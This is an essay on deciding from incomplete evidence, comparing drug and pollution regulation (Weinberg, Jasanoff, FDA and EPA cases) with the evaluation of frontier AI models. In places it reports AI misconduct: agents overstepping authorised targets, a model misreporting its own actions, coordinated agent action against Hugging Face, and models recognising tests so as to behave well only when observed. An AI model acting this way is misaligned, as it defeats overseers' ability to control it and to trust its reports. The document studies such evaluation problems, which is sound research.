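# Deciding on incomplete technical evidence: precedents from regulatory science and their use for AI evaluations

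## Deciding before the evidence is complete

When an AI company finishes a new model, it has to choose whether to release it, limit who may use it, or hold it back. The company bases this choice partly on evaluations, which are tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies and governments treat the results as evidence about the model's risks and its performance in use, but for most evaluations, nobody has shown that the results predict what happens once the public has the model. Medical regulators face a similar problem when they rule on drugs and devices years before anyone can know the full effects. Over several decades they have developed ways of making these decisions, some much better than others. We don't yet know how much of their experience applies to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

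OpenAI faced such a choice in September 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that the company had scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it kept to what the user had authorised and one of whether it accurately reported its own actions.

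Those scores describe the model's behavior in tests, but the decision depended on how often it would overstep its instructions with real users and what damage that would do. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, thought OpenAI was plainly right, since nobody would let a carmaker sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. But he added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. The comparison with brakes is weaker here because engineers have a fair idea of how brake failures on a test track translate into crashes on the road, while nobody has a comparable figure for an AI model that oversteps its instructions in a test.

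Good scores raise the same difficulty. After its agents took coordinated action against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a hard or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% of cases when run without its usual safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

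### What it takes to validate an evaluation

Some evaluations measure capabilities, meaning what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone break into a computer network. Others measure propensities, meaning how a model tends to behave, such as whether it lies about its own work. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) makes this distinction and adds that both kinds usually leave out who is using the model and for what.

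*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how evaluators test a model for dangerous capabilities. They list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful ones, and try to get the model to do the proxy tasks. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as holding it back. If the model fails, the evaluators infer that it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to release.

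That last inference assumes that the evaluators thought of every important route to harm and elicited the model's best performance. It also assumes that any model able to do the harm could do the proxy task. One unforeseen way to do the harm without that ability is enough to break the argument. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to defend these assumptions when the worry is a human misusing the model, because evaluators can learn what an attacker would know. They see no way, at present, to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own.

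Validation replaces such arguments with a track record. Validating an evaluation means showing that its results predict the real-world outcome that the decision is about. Evaluators would commit to a forecast before each model's release, measure the outcome once the model is in use, and compare the two over enough models to tell skill from luck. An unvalidated evaluation may still be good, but nobody knows how good it is.

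Someone who chooses between AI models on benchmark scores alone can miss differences in reliability. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard benchmarks barely differed from those of more reliable models.

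The closest thing to a proper validation comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the team used the rates it found as forecasts. After release, they ran the same grader on real traffic. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's existing test, which used prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave, was correct 54% of the time on the same categories, little better than chance.

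So validation is possible, and it can show that a test in regular use has hardly any predictive value for the question at hand. But the new method also has weaknesses. For one model, GPT-5.4, it did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It also estimated the rate of one misbehaviour at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the true figure was 35.2, a 21-fold error. The study measures misbehaviour in conversations, as labelled by a grader, and does not examine whether anyone was harmed.

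One problem with ordinary tests is that they are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave an AI model the full records of a range of sessions and asked it which were tests and which were real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the sessions from each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. If a model can tell the difference, its good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use.

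### Why the outcomes are late, rare or too dangerous to produce

If validation only needs outcomes, we can try to collect them. This works for everyday misbehaviour, as OpenAI's study shows, but mostly doesn't work for the harms that matter most.

Some harms appear only long after a model is released. The OpenAI study covers four model releases between August 2025 and March 2026, so a harm that takes a year to appear would be found after the company had moved on to another model. Regulators could still learn from it, but only if findings about an old model apply to its successors.

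Others are rare, and here one can do the sums. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the point that a developer can work out before running a test how much a clean result would prove. Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations, each independent of the rest. The chance that a sample of n conversations contains no failure at all is

(1 − p)^n

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in a sample of 520 is about 0.5%, so a clean result is strong evidence that the true rate is lower. But for a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, an example that Williams and colleagues use, the chance of seeing none in a sample of one million is about 90%. Ruling out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence takes roughly 3/p conversations without a failure, which in this case is 30 million, and assumes that the sample resembles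 real use. A product with hundreds of millions of users would produce such a failure many times.

Some outcomes are too harmful to produce on purpose. No one can validate a test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons by giving the model to would-be attackers and counting attacks. Williams and colleagues face a milder version of this problem with AI agents, which edit files and send requests over networks. An unreleased model running on live systems could do the damage that the test is meant to predict. The researchers use a second AI model to imitate the outside systems instead, which is safer but again raises the question of whether the test is realistic.

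OpenAI may have been right to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, but holding a model back also prevents anyone from gathering evidence of how it behaves in public use.

### Two ways of being wrong

A decision to release or hold a model can go wrong in two ways: releasing a model that should have been held (a *wrong release*) or holding one that should have been released (a *wrong hold*). With a given test, a stricter pass mark leads to fewer wrong releases but more wrong holds, and a laxer one does the reverse, so reducing both kinds of error requires better evidence.

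A toy model makes clear what validation would add. Let p now be the probability that a model is seriously harmful, H the loss from releasing a harmful one, and B the benefit forgone by holding a harmless one. Releasing has an expected loss of pH, and holding has an expected loss of (1 − p)B. Holding is therefore the better choice whenever

p > B / (B + H)

If the harm would be 19 times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 5%.

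Suppose, using invented numbers, that p is 10% before any testing and the model then passes its evaluation. If 80% of harmful models and 20% of harmless ones fail that evaluation, the pass lowers p to about 2.7%, and the developer should release. If only 30% of harmful models fail it, and the rate for harmless ones is still 20%, the pass lowers p only to about 8.9%, and the developer should hold. The developer sees the same model pass in both cases but should make opposite decisions. Validation would show whether the evaluation catches 80% of harmful models or 30%. Without it, decision-makers have to guess, and much of the argument about a test result is about that guess.

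Waiting for better evidence also carries risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The effect of waiting depends on the default. When a product needs permission, waiting keeps it off the market, and people who would have benefited go without it. When companies can release what they like, the product goes out while the government waits, and the people it harms are left unprotected. With GPT-6.1 Astra, the company set the default itself. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, objected to that but welcomed the result.

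A wrong release is also easier to notice than a wrong hold. It leaves injured people and incident reports, while people harmed by a wrong hold usually don't know that they missed something that would have helped them. Critics of drug regulation have long argued that this biases officials towards caution, since the public blames them for drugs that kill people but seldom for drugs that arrive late. An AI company can lose sales by delaying a release, so it may well be biased towards releasing.

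### The drug regulator's version of the problem

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with both errors for longer than most agencies. It *approves* a new drug when the manufacturer's own studies show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. It *clears* most of the medical devices that it reviews before sale. Clearance is a different and usually less demanding standard, which requires the manufacturer to show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.

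In both cases, regulators use premarket evidence, such as laboratory work and clinical trials, and postmarket evidence, which comes from reports of side effects and further studies once the product is in use. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) recommend the same arrangement for AI in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, and give Covid-19 vaccines as an example. Reports to a US database of adverse events helped reveal cases of heart muscle inflammation, and officials issued a warning and changed the dosing advice for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. Regulators can also use what they learn after release to improve the tests they require before it, but AI evaluation mostly lacks this feedback.

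A 1938 law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe, but Congress did not require substantial evidence of efficacy from adequate and well-controlled studies until the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. The change was prompted by thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, most of them outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to let it onto the American market because she thought the safety data poor and had seen reports of nerve damage. She made the right decision on incomplete evidence, without knowing about the birth defects.

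The HIV/AIDS epidemic showed how the 1962 standard could harm patients. Trials that wait for deaths or serious illness take years, and patients in the 1980s did not have that long. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) traces the FDA's faster route for serious diseases to the delays that those trial standards caused. It also cites an estimate that early access through this route had gained cancer patients 263,000 years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months for each of 911,000 people. This gives some idea of the harm that a wrong decision to wait can do.

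### The precedents and how to judge them

Regulators and those who study them have come up with several ways of acting before the evidence is in:

- They separate the questions that science can answer from those that it can state but not answer, which the physicist Alvin Weinberg called trans-scientific.
- They ask panels of outside experts to turn disputed evidence into advice.
- They accept a surrogate endpoint, an earlier or cheaper measure such as cholesterol, in place of the outcome that matters to patients, such as heart attacks.
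- They use statistics from many trials to check whether a surrogate really does predict that outcome.
- They approve a drug provisionally and require the manufacturer to confirm the benefit later.
- They clear a new product because it closely resembles an old one.

None of these methods is worth copying just because a respected agency uses it. One test is whether the method leads to better decisions than the agency would otherwise have made, counting wrong holds as well as wrong releases. Speed alone does not count as better, and neither does a low number of scandals, which an agency can achieve by approving very little. Any method for deciding on incomplete evidence will produce some errors, so the other test is whether someone finds and corrects them. That depends largely on who has the duty to look for mistakes, how long they take, and whether they have the power to reverse the decision.

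## Questions that science can state but not answer

Asking for better evidence only helps if someone can produce it. Alvin Weinberg, who ran the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American centre for nuclear research, thought that in many public arguments about technology nobody could produce it. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), he used the term *trans-scientific* for questions of fact "which can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". Politicians keep asking such questions because they have to make decisions, and Weinberg thought scientists were often reluctant to admit they had no answer.

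### Eight billion mice

His main example was low-dose radiation. High-dose experiments had shown that about 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. Regulators at the time accepted a public dose of around 150 millirem a year. For X-rays, a roentgen is close to a rem, so 150 millirem is one two-hundredth of the doubling dose. If the response is linear, meaning that half the dose does half the damage, that dose raises the mutation rate by 0.5 per cent.

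Weinberg wrote that detecting an increase that small with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice. Even 60% confidence, which is of little use, would take 195 million.

He didn't show his working, but we can reconstruct it. Take two equal groups of mice, expose one, and suppose that M mutations turn up in the other. The exposed group should have 0.005M more. Both counts also vary by chance, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of about √(2M). For the extra mutations to stand out at 95% confidence, they have to reach 1.645 standard deviations:

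0.005M = 1.645 × √(2M), which gives M ≈ 216,000

Weinberg's total then implies that researchers could spot a mutation in only about one mouse in 18,500. His figure for 60% confidence fits the same calculation. At that level, the extra mutations need to reach only 0.253 standard deviations. The number of mice grows with the square of that threshold, so the experiment needs about 42 times fewer mice, or 190 million. If anything, 8 billion is too low, since an experiment of that size would still miss a real effect about half the time.

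A regulator who used a straight-line estimate instead of the mouse experiment would be assuming that the effect is proportional to dose, which is in doubt. Weinberg mentioned indirect evidence that the curve is quadratic at low doses. If it were purely quadratic, one two-hundredth of the dose would have one forty-thousandth of the effect, and the mutation rate would rise by 0.0025% instead of 0.5%. No experiment of any size could show that a dose is harmless, because finding no effect only limits how large the effect can be.

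### Reactors, dams and people

Very improbable events pose a similar problem. To estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, engineers draw a tree of the failures that could lead to one and combine the failure rates of the parts, many of which they know from testing. They might arrive at one accident per reactor every 10 million years. Weinberg distrusted such figures because nobody could prove that the tree included every way for the reactor to fail, and nobody could check the answer. Even if we ran something like 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, we'd expect to see only one accident.

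Weinberg also counted much of engineering as trans-scientific. Engineers have deadlines and budgets, so they work with the data they have and add extra strength where they are unsure. They can build a full-size prototype of a jet engine and fix what breaks, but they can't do this for the Aswan Dam. Because a dam may stand for a century, it is also impractical to wait and see how one ages before starting the next.

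Weinberg also listed much of social science. Social scientists can sometimes predict how large groups behave on average, but policy often depends on what individuals do. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy had to guess what Khrushchev would do. Weinberg's last class, choices about which research is most worth doing, doesn't meet his own definition, because these are questions of value and the definition covers only questions of fact.

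### What scientists owe the public

Weinberg thought a scientist's most important duty in these debates was to say where the science ends. He complained that neither side in the bitter argument over low-dose radiation, the critics John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin or the nuclear scientists who opposed them, would say that science could not resolve the question. Scientists could still bring knowledge and some discipline to the rest of the argument, but their opinions there would not have the authority of a scientific finding.

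Weinberg wanted scientists to answer everything they could first. For the remaining questions, he favoured adversary hearings like those for American reactor licences, where opposing sides face cross-examination before a board with the power to decide. Questions of value would go to ordinary politics. He used a proposed supersonic airliner to show the division. Scientists already agreed that more sunlight causes more skin cancer. The effect of the plane's exhaust on the ozone layer was partly open, and a hearing might help. He left the decision on whether to build the plane to politicians.

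Weinberg valued hearings because cross-examination can force experts to admit the limits of what they know, though he agreed that lawyers' methods are poor at judging scientific competence. The law professor Harold Green objected that the public's representatives usually know less than the company's, so the agency has to supply the knowledge they lack. This gap could be even wider for AI, since the developer holds the model and the records of its use.

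Weinberg also wanted the public in the debate, even though he expected exaggeration. He partly credited public debate for the fact that American reactors had containment shells to hold in the radiation from a severe accident. Soviet pressurised-water reactors had none until shortly before he wrote, because Soviet engineers considered such an accident not credible.

Weinberg's other remedy was to change the technology so that the unanswerable question matters less. By 1972 companies could build reactors that emitted a hundredth or less of the permitted dose, which made the dispute over whether that dose was safe much less heated. In *Science and Its Limits* (1985), he added ways to live with the uncertainty. He suggested ignoring man-made exposures that are small compared with natural ones, although he conceded that science can't settle how large the safety margin should be. He also trusted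 comparisons of risk more than absolute estimates. If two reactors are identical except that one has a second backup water supply, engineers can estimate the ratio of their risks by studying that one part.

### Unanswerable, or unanswered so far?

The Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks found the idea useful but thought that Weinberg had failed to separate two kinds of question. In a letter to *Minerva*, which had published Weinberg's paper, Brooks distinguished questions that are inherently unanswerable by the institutions of science from those that are unanswerable only in the current state of knowledge. The letter had the same title as the paper, *Science and Trans-Science*. A regulator should treat the two kinds differently, because it makes sense to pay for research and plan to revisit the decision when a question is merely unanswered, but not to wait for an answer that no research could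 provide.

Weinberg's examples support Brooks. The mouse experiment had to be so large because researchers in 1972 could detect so few mutations. They can now count mutations by sequencing DNA. *Coal Tar-Based Driveway Sealant Extract Induces Mutations* (2026), which studied a chemical rather than radiation, reports 103 distinct mutations in the germ cells of its unexposed mice. About 2,100 groups of that size, and as many again exposed to radiation, would supply the mutations required by the calculation above. The comparison is rough, and differences between animals could easily hide an effect of half a per cent. But the required experiment is now several orders of magnitude smaller, so the need for 8 billion mice was largely due to the methods of the day. Better sequencing doesn't help researchers extrapolate from mice to humans, and it can't prove that a dose is harmless.

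Weinberg himself later showed that questions about accident rates can also be partly answered. *Science and Its Limits* discusses a 1975 study, led by Norman Rasmussen, that put the chance of a core melt at 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The core at Three Mile Island melted when reactors had run for only about 700 reactor-years in total. At Rasmussen's rate, the chance of a melt that early was between 3% and 4%, though Weinberg noted that the reactor differed from the ones in the study. Another 1,500 reactor-years then passed without a melt. If the true rate had been 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, the chance of going that long without a melt would have been only 22%.

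Weinberg concluded that time "annihilates uncertainty" about how often accidents happen. If the world's 500 or so light-water reactors reached the year 2000 without another core melt, he would have 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than 1 in 3,000 per reactor per year. That isn't very comforting, because 500 reactors at that rate would have a core melt every six years. The method also works only if reactors stay much the same for decades, whereas AI companies replace their models within months.

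How a particular leader decides in a particular crisis is a better candidate for a question that experiments can never answer, because nobody can run the crisis again. But Brooks's distinction is little help to an official who must decide this year, because a question that science will answer in 2040 is as open now as one that it will never answer.

### What a clean result rules out

Weinberg's bound on core melts comes from the same calculation as the 30 million clean conversations needed to rule out a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A model with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n independent tests without a failure. To find the highest rate that such a clean run leaves open, set that chance to 5%:

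(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. A model with a failure rate above 3/n would produce a clean run less than one time in 20, so we can rule such rates out with 95% confidence. (This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3/n. That probability also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.)

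If a trial of 3,000 patients finds no cases of a side effect, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. Drug-safety specialists get this figure from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule's use for side effects that never appeared in a drug's trials.

AI test sets are often too small to rule out rare failures. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 174, according to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The largest of the eight test sets examined in that paper has 2,100 prompts and can rule out rates above 1 in 701. Bounding the rate at one in a million takes about three million tests with no failures. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of tests, so reaching one in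 a million takes about 4.7 million tests.

A large developer might be able to run three million short chats and grade them automatically. If each test instead required an AI agent to work for an hour, three million tests would take about 340 years of running time, which the developer would have to divide among many machines.

Evaluators can estimate the probability of a rare harmful act with fewer test runs when the act has to pass through several stages. Suppose it takes three steps, and each happens one time in 100 once the step before has happened. The whole sequence then has a probability of one in a million, but evaluators can start some tests from the beginning and others from the later stages, and estimate the probability of each step with a few thousand runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) uses a method of this kind for AI agents. The method resembles the reactor engineers'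 accident tree and has the same weakness, since the estimate leaves out any route to harm that the evaluators didn't think of.

### When a million tests count as one

The 3/n rule assumes that every test is an independent draw from the situations the model will meet in use, but often the draws aren't independent. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), each model gave 9,000 answers to 90 prompts, or 100 per prompt. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1 (an invented figure), the standard correction divides 9,000 by 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9, so the 9,000 answers are equivalent to about 826 independent ones.

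Users also adapt. Someone trying to misuse a model reads each refusal and rephrases the request, and once an attack works, other people can copy it. The failure rate can then jump overnight even though the model hasn't changed, so a bound on it from last month's tests may no longer hold.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that in adaptive testing, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one test, not a hundred. One such test can still be very informative. If it would elicit harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, a model that passes is left with one-ninth the prior odds of being unsafe. With fixed prompts that elicit harm once in 1,000 tries from an unsafe model and once in 2,000 from an acceptable one, the same reduction takes about 4,400 prompts with no harmful reply. But evaluators can know the 90% figure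 only if they have tried the method on a model they know is capable of the harm, and laboratories almost never report such a figure.

The rule fails completely if a model can recognise tests and behaves well whenever it does. Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a model does this and will misbehave in real use. Such a model would pass three million tests as easily as one, so a clean run can't lower our 10% estimate. It will probably raise the estimate slightly, because it rules out models that misbehave openly.

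Finally, the tests may leave out the conditions that matter. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested in very little snow but whose owner lives where it snows all the time. If one test drive in 10,000 involves snow, a programme of 1,000 drives has about a 90% chance of including none. A clean record from those drives would be accurate for the roads tested but would give the owner almost no information about how safe the car is in snow.

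### Which AI questions a test could settle

An AI model is more like Weinberg's jet engine than his dam, in that the developer has the finished product and can test it as often as it likes. What the developer lacks is the real conditions of use. The questions that people ask about AI models therefore differ a good deal in how far testing can take them:

| Question | What would answer it | Standing |
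|---|---|---|
| How often does a chatbot mislead ordinary users? | Forecasts from tests, then counts from real conversations | Answerable now |
| Do scores on a hacking test predict what attackers do with a model? | Incident records for many models, set beside their scores | Unanswered so far |
| Does an agent fail disastrously once in 10 million long tasks? | About 30 million realistic, independent runs | Answerable in principle, out of reach in practice |
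| Will a future model escape human control and cause a catastrophe? | No feasible test before the decision | Unanswerable in time |
| How much risk is the benefit worth? | No test at all | A question of value |

Researchers could validate an evaluation of the kind in the top two rows, as OpenAI's comparison of simulated and real conversations came close to doing for everyday misbehaviour. The hacking question is harder to answer, mainly because victims may not report attacks and investigators may not learn which model the attacker used. Governments and companies could close these gaps in record-keeping if they were willing to pay for it. Calling the question trans-scientific would be a mistake and would give them an excuse not to collect the data.

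More money would not settle whether AI could cause a catastrophe. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) points out that gathering evidence about such risks typically requires building powerful AI, which increases the danger if the danger is real. Some people cite this kind of uncertainty as an objection to licensing AI models like drugs. Evaluators can answer parts of the question, such as whether a model ignores instructions or can copy itself to another computer, and a bad result on either would be a good reason to hold the model back. If the results are good, someone still has to judge how the parts combine in a situation that nobody has seen.

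Weinberg's advice to change the technology may be the most useful part of his argument for AI evaluations. A developer that can't establish how often an agent would misuse a customer's bank account can build the agent without access to bank accounts. The agent is then less useful, but the developer no longer needs to know the misuse rate. This works less well for general-purpose models, because customers pay for the broad access that creates the risk.

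Someone also has to decide which row a question belongs in, and the developer has an interest in the result. It can avoid an expensive test by persuading a regulator that the question is unanswerable, or avoid a public argument by persuading the regulator that existing tests have answered it. Weinberg left the sorting to scientists, but Sheila Jasanoff, who studies how governments use science, sees the label "trans-scientific" as another way of claiming authority.

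## How expert advisers turn disputed evidence into advice

In the 1970s and 1980s, American regulators had to rule on chemicals, foods and air pollutants while scientists still disagreed about the evidence. The regulators asked committees of outside experts what the evidence supported. In *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science*, Jasanoff (1993) compared four cases from the FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to find out why some committees ended the argument while others made it worse.

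### Science made for a decision

The kind of science the committees had to judge is part of the explanation. Jasanoff contrasts research science with *regulatory science*, which is knowledge that people produce and judge for a public decision, under that decision's deadlines and legal duties.

| | Research science | Regulatory science |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original and significant findings | Findings that bear on a policy |
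| Institutions | Universities | Government and industry |
| Products | Published papers | Studies and data analyses, often unpublished |
| Time allowed | Open-ended | Legal deadlines, political pressure |
| Accountable to | Other scientists | Congress, courts and the media |
| Standard of proof | Methods that peers accept, statistical significance | Approved protocols, agency guidelines, legal tests such as "substantial evidence" |

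She calls these ideal types, and real work often mixes them. Most evaluations of frontier models resemble the regulatory type, since developers run them before a launch to support a decision and often publish only part of the results. A scientist who did comparable work for governments in the 1980s called it "not science, but 'screening'" (from a book by Liora Salter, quoted in Nerlich 2014, *You say regulatory science, I say mandated science*).

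Agencies often can't wait for stronger evidence as researchers can, and American courts have allowed for that. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that agencies "are not limited to scientific fact, to 95% certainties", so the EPA could act on a risk before anyone had proved harm. Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, explains why this freedom left the agency vulnerable to challenge. Scientists build on each other's research findings, which gives them a chance to notice errors. But a regulatory finding, such as "this chemical causes cancer", leads to a decision, and in her account scientists do not go on to test it, so its credibility depends on how the agency reached it.

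The EPA tried to win trust by writing down its reasoning. In 1972 it relied on seven principles about what causes cancer when it moved against the pesticide DDT. By 1975 it had 17, and by 1985 the White House science office had drawn up 31 for agencies to build on. The extra detail didn't end the disputes, because every assumption the EPA spelled out gave its opponents something to attack. The EPA also still had plenty of discretion. Its 1986 guidelines set a default method for estimating risk at low doses but allowed a different one when there was substantial evidence about how a chemical acts in the body. The EPA decided whether the evidence was substantial enough.

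### What an advisory committee does

A committee's influence depends a good deal on what the agency asks it to do. The FDA often lets outside experts make the first assessment of a drug or food additive. They read the literature, judge whether there is a significant risk, and occasionally recommend what to do about it. At the EPA, staff usually write the assessment, and a committee checks whether it is balanced, covers the relevant data and supports its conclusions. Jasanoff points out that judges ask agencies much the same questions, but scientists are better able to assess the answers. She also warns that the longer an agency waits to consult its experts, the more the agency and the experts are likely to differ in how they read the evidence.

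Some questions that sound purely technical can't be answered by any one science. Ed Levy, whom Nerlich quotes, studied an FDA committee on skin and eye drugs whose members vote on whether a drug is safe and effective. Toxicologists can test for toxic effects, and other specialists can measure how the body absorbs and clears the drug, but no discipline has a test for whether these results together justify giving patients the drug. Each member therefore has to judge matters outside their own field.

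Officials must also choose the members. The EPA's Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which reviews the evidence behind limits on common air pollutants, has seven standing members. According to Balmes, in *Science and the Protection of Public Health*, about a dozen consultants join them for each review, and members typically come from universities and industry research organisations. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (2019) observes that officials tend to pick advisers who share their politics. Scientists vigorously opposed a proposal to remedy this by giving industry and environmental groups their own seats on the EPA's main Science Advisory Board. The EPA instead sought a range of scientific and philosophical positions informally, which works only if the officials choosing are honest. In 1983 a congressional investigation disclosed a "hit list" of scientists whom EPA staff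 had allegedly considered too sympathetic to the environment to appoint.

The committee and the agency also have to agree on which questions belong to the committee. Sociologists use the term *boundary work* for drawing the line between science and policy in a way that settles who has authority over a question. STS Infrastructures traces the term to Thomas Gieryn, who used it for the ways scientists protect their own community's authority, and credits Jasanoff with applying it to advisers and agencies. Air pollution law, for example, depends on the meaning of "adverse health effect". Suppose ozone makes joggers cough for an hour. Scientists can measure the coughing, but someone has to decide whether it counts as adverse. The committee has the last word if that is a scientific question, and the head of the EPA does if it is a policy question.

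An agency can usually reject its expert advisers' advice, with some damage to its reputation. In September 2006 the clean-air committee wrote unanimously to the head of the EPA that his new limits on fine particles did not provide the "adequate margin of safety" required by law. The Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* calls the letter unprecedented. The committee had good evidence of harm to people at low levels of pollution, but how much margin is adequate depends on how much risk and cost people should accept. Advisers can also protest by resigning, as three FDA advisers did in 2021 after the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against their committee's advice.

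### Ozone and carbon monoxide

The EPA handled its advisers badly in one review of the ozone limit and well in the next. In the late 1970s its official panel criticised the data and arguments behind a proposed limit, and the EPA turned to a friendlier panel under Carl Shy, a scientist known to favour stricter controls. It also argued that the meaning of "adverse health effect" was a policy matter that the official panel didn't need to review. The oil industry sued, and the court thought it serious that the EPA hadn't fully consulted the official panel, but let the limit stand because the rest of the record supported it.

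For the next review, EPA staff met the clean-air committee at least twice, once over their summary of the science and once over their reasons for the proposed limit. They also let the committee discuss what counts as an adverse effect and how to assess the risk. The committee eventually supported the approach to risk assessment that had troubled the earlier panel. Jasanoff gives much of the credit to the new procedure, citing transcripts of the meetings, but also notes that the EPA had improved its methods in the meantime. One case isn't enough to separate the effect of the new procedure from that of the improved methods.

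In the carbon monoxide case, the evidence itself came into question when problems emerged in research by Wilbert Aronow, an EPA consultant. The agency turned to the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit body that it had founded with the car industry in 1980. The EPA and the industry funded the institute jointly, and scientific panels kept both at a distance from its research. The institute ran a new study at several centres of how short exposures to carbon monoxide affect exercise in people with coronary artery disease. The study appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1989 and, as Jasanoff reports, caused no political controversy. Joint funding made it hard for either side to dismiss the results as the other's work, but it also helped that an experiment could answer the question.

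### Apples and salad bars

The EPA's worst experience was with Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. Agency staff concluded from animal tests that Alar posed a significant cancer risk and should promptly come off the market. The Scientific Advisory Panel, which reviews the EPA's pesticide decisions, judged that all the animal studies were flawed and that the staff should not have used them to calculate a risk. The EPA felt it could no longer act and asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, for more tests. Environmental groups sued to force a decision on the existing evidence but lost on procedural grounds.

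Uniroyal's tests then appeared to confirm the earlier findings. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, published its own risk estimate, which relied partly on the studies the panel had rejected. The public trusted this estimate more than the EPA's figures, and Uniroyal withdrew the product under pressure from consumers.

The panel may well have been right that the studies were poor, but the EPA treated that judgement about data as settling whether people should go on eating treated apples while Uniroyal ran better tests. It was the EPA's job to weigh a wrong release against a wrong hold. Jasanoff similarly says that the scientific assessment took over the policymaker's role. Environmentalists began to suspect that the panel was on industry's side, which further weakened its advice.

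The FDA had more success with sulfites, which stop prepared food from discolouring. After doctors reported severe, sometimes fatal, allergic reactions, the agency paid a federation of scientific societies to convene a panel. The panel recommended warning labels in its draft report, then held a public meeting and heard from consumer groups, food companies and researchers. Afterwards it still thought that sulfites were safe for most people at the permitted doses, but it no longer thought that labels would protect sensitive people in every setting. It advised the FDA to ban sulfites in some foods, most notably fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA did so and met no serious opposition, even though nobody had established the size of the risk.

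### Why some advice lasted

Jasanoff concludes that advice lasts when the experts, the agency and other interested parties can negotiate, and the experts remain visibly separate from the officials who decide. In the first ozone review, the EPA shut its experts out of questions they cared about. In the Alar case, the law had the panel rule on the staff's work like a judge, which left little room for discussion.

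Jasanoff's cases could also be explained by how easy each dispute was to settle. People had died after eating sulfites, for example, and a partial ban probably cost restaurants little. She partly accepts this explanation, writing that a dispute is more likely to end if the issue is narrow and a small community of experts has already studied the substance well. The broader dispute over how to infer human cancer risks from animal tests was still going on when she wrote. We can't tell from four cases how much the procedure mattered.

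A good procedure can also lose its value when a committee's members change. In 2018 the EPA dismissed the members of its clean-air committee and appointed new ones, who recommended limiting the types of population studies the agency could use. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health said this put the EPA in a double bind, because accepting the advice would change its whole approach to assessing evidence, while ignoring it would further weaken confidence in scientific review. The school blamed the administration's reliance on scientists with industry funding. In *Bad Science Makes for Bad Government*, Randall defended the new committee, arguing that the real issue was how to limit experts' discretion, including their freedom to choose which studies count. Randall's concern about discretion is reasonable, but replacing the experts gives that discretion to other people without limiting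 it.

### Labels that claim authority

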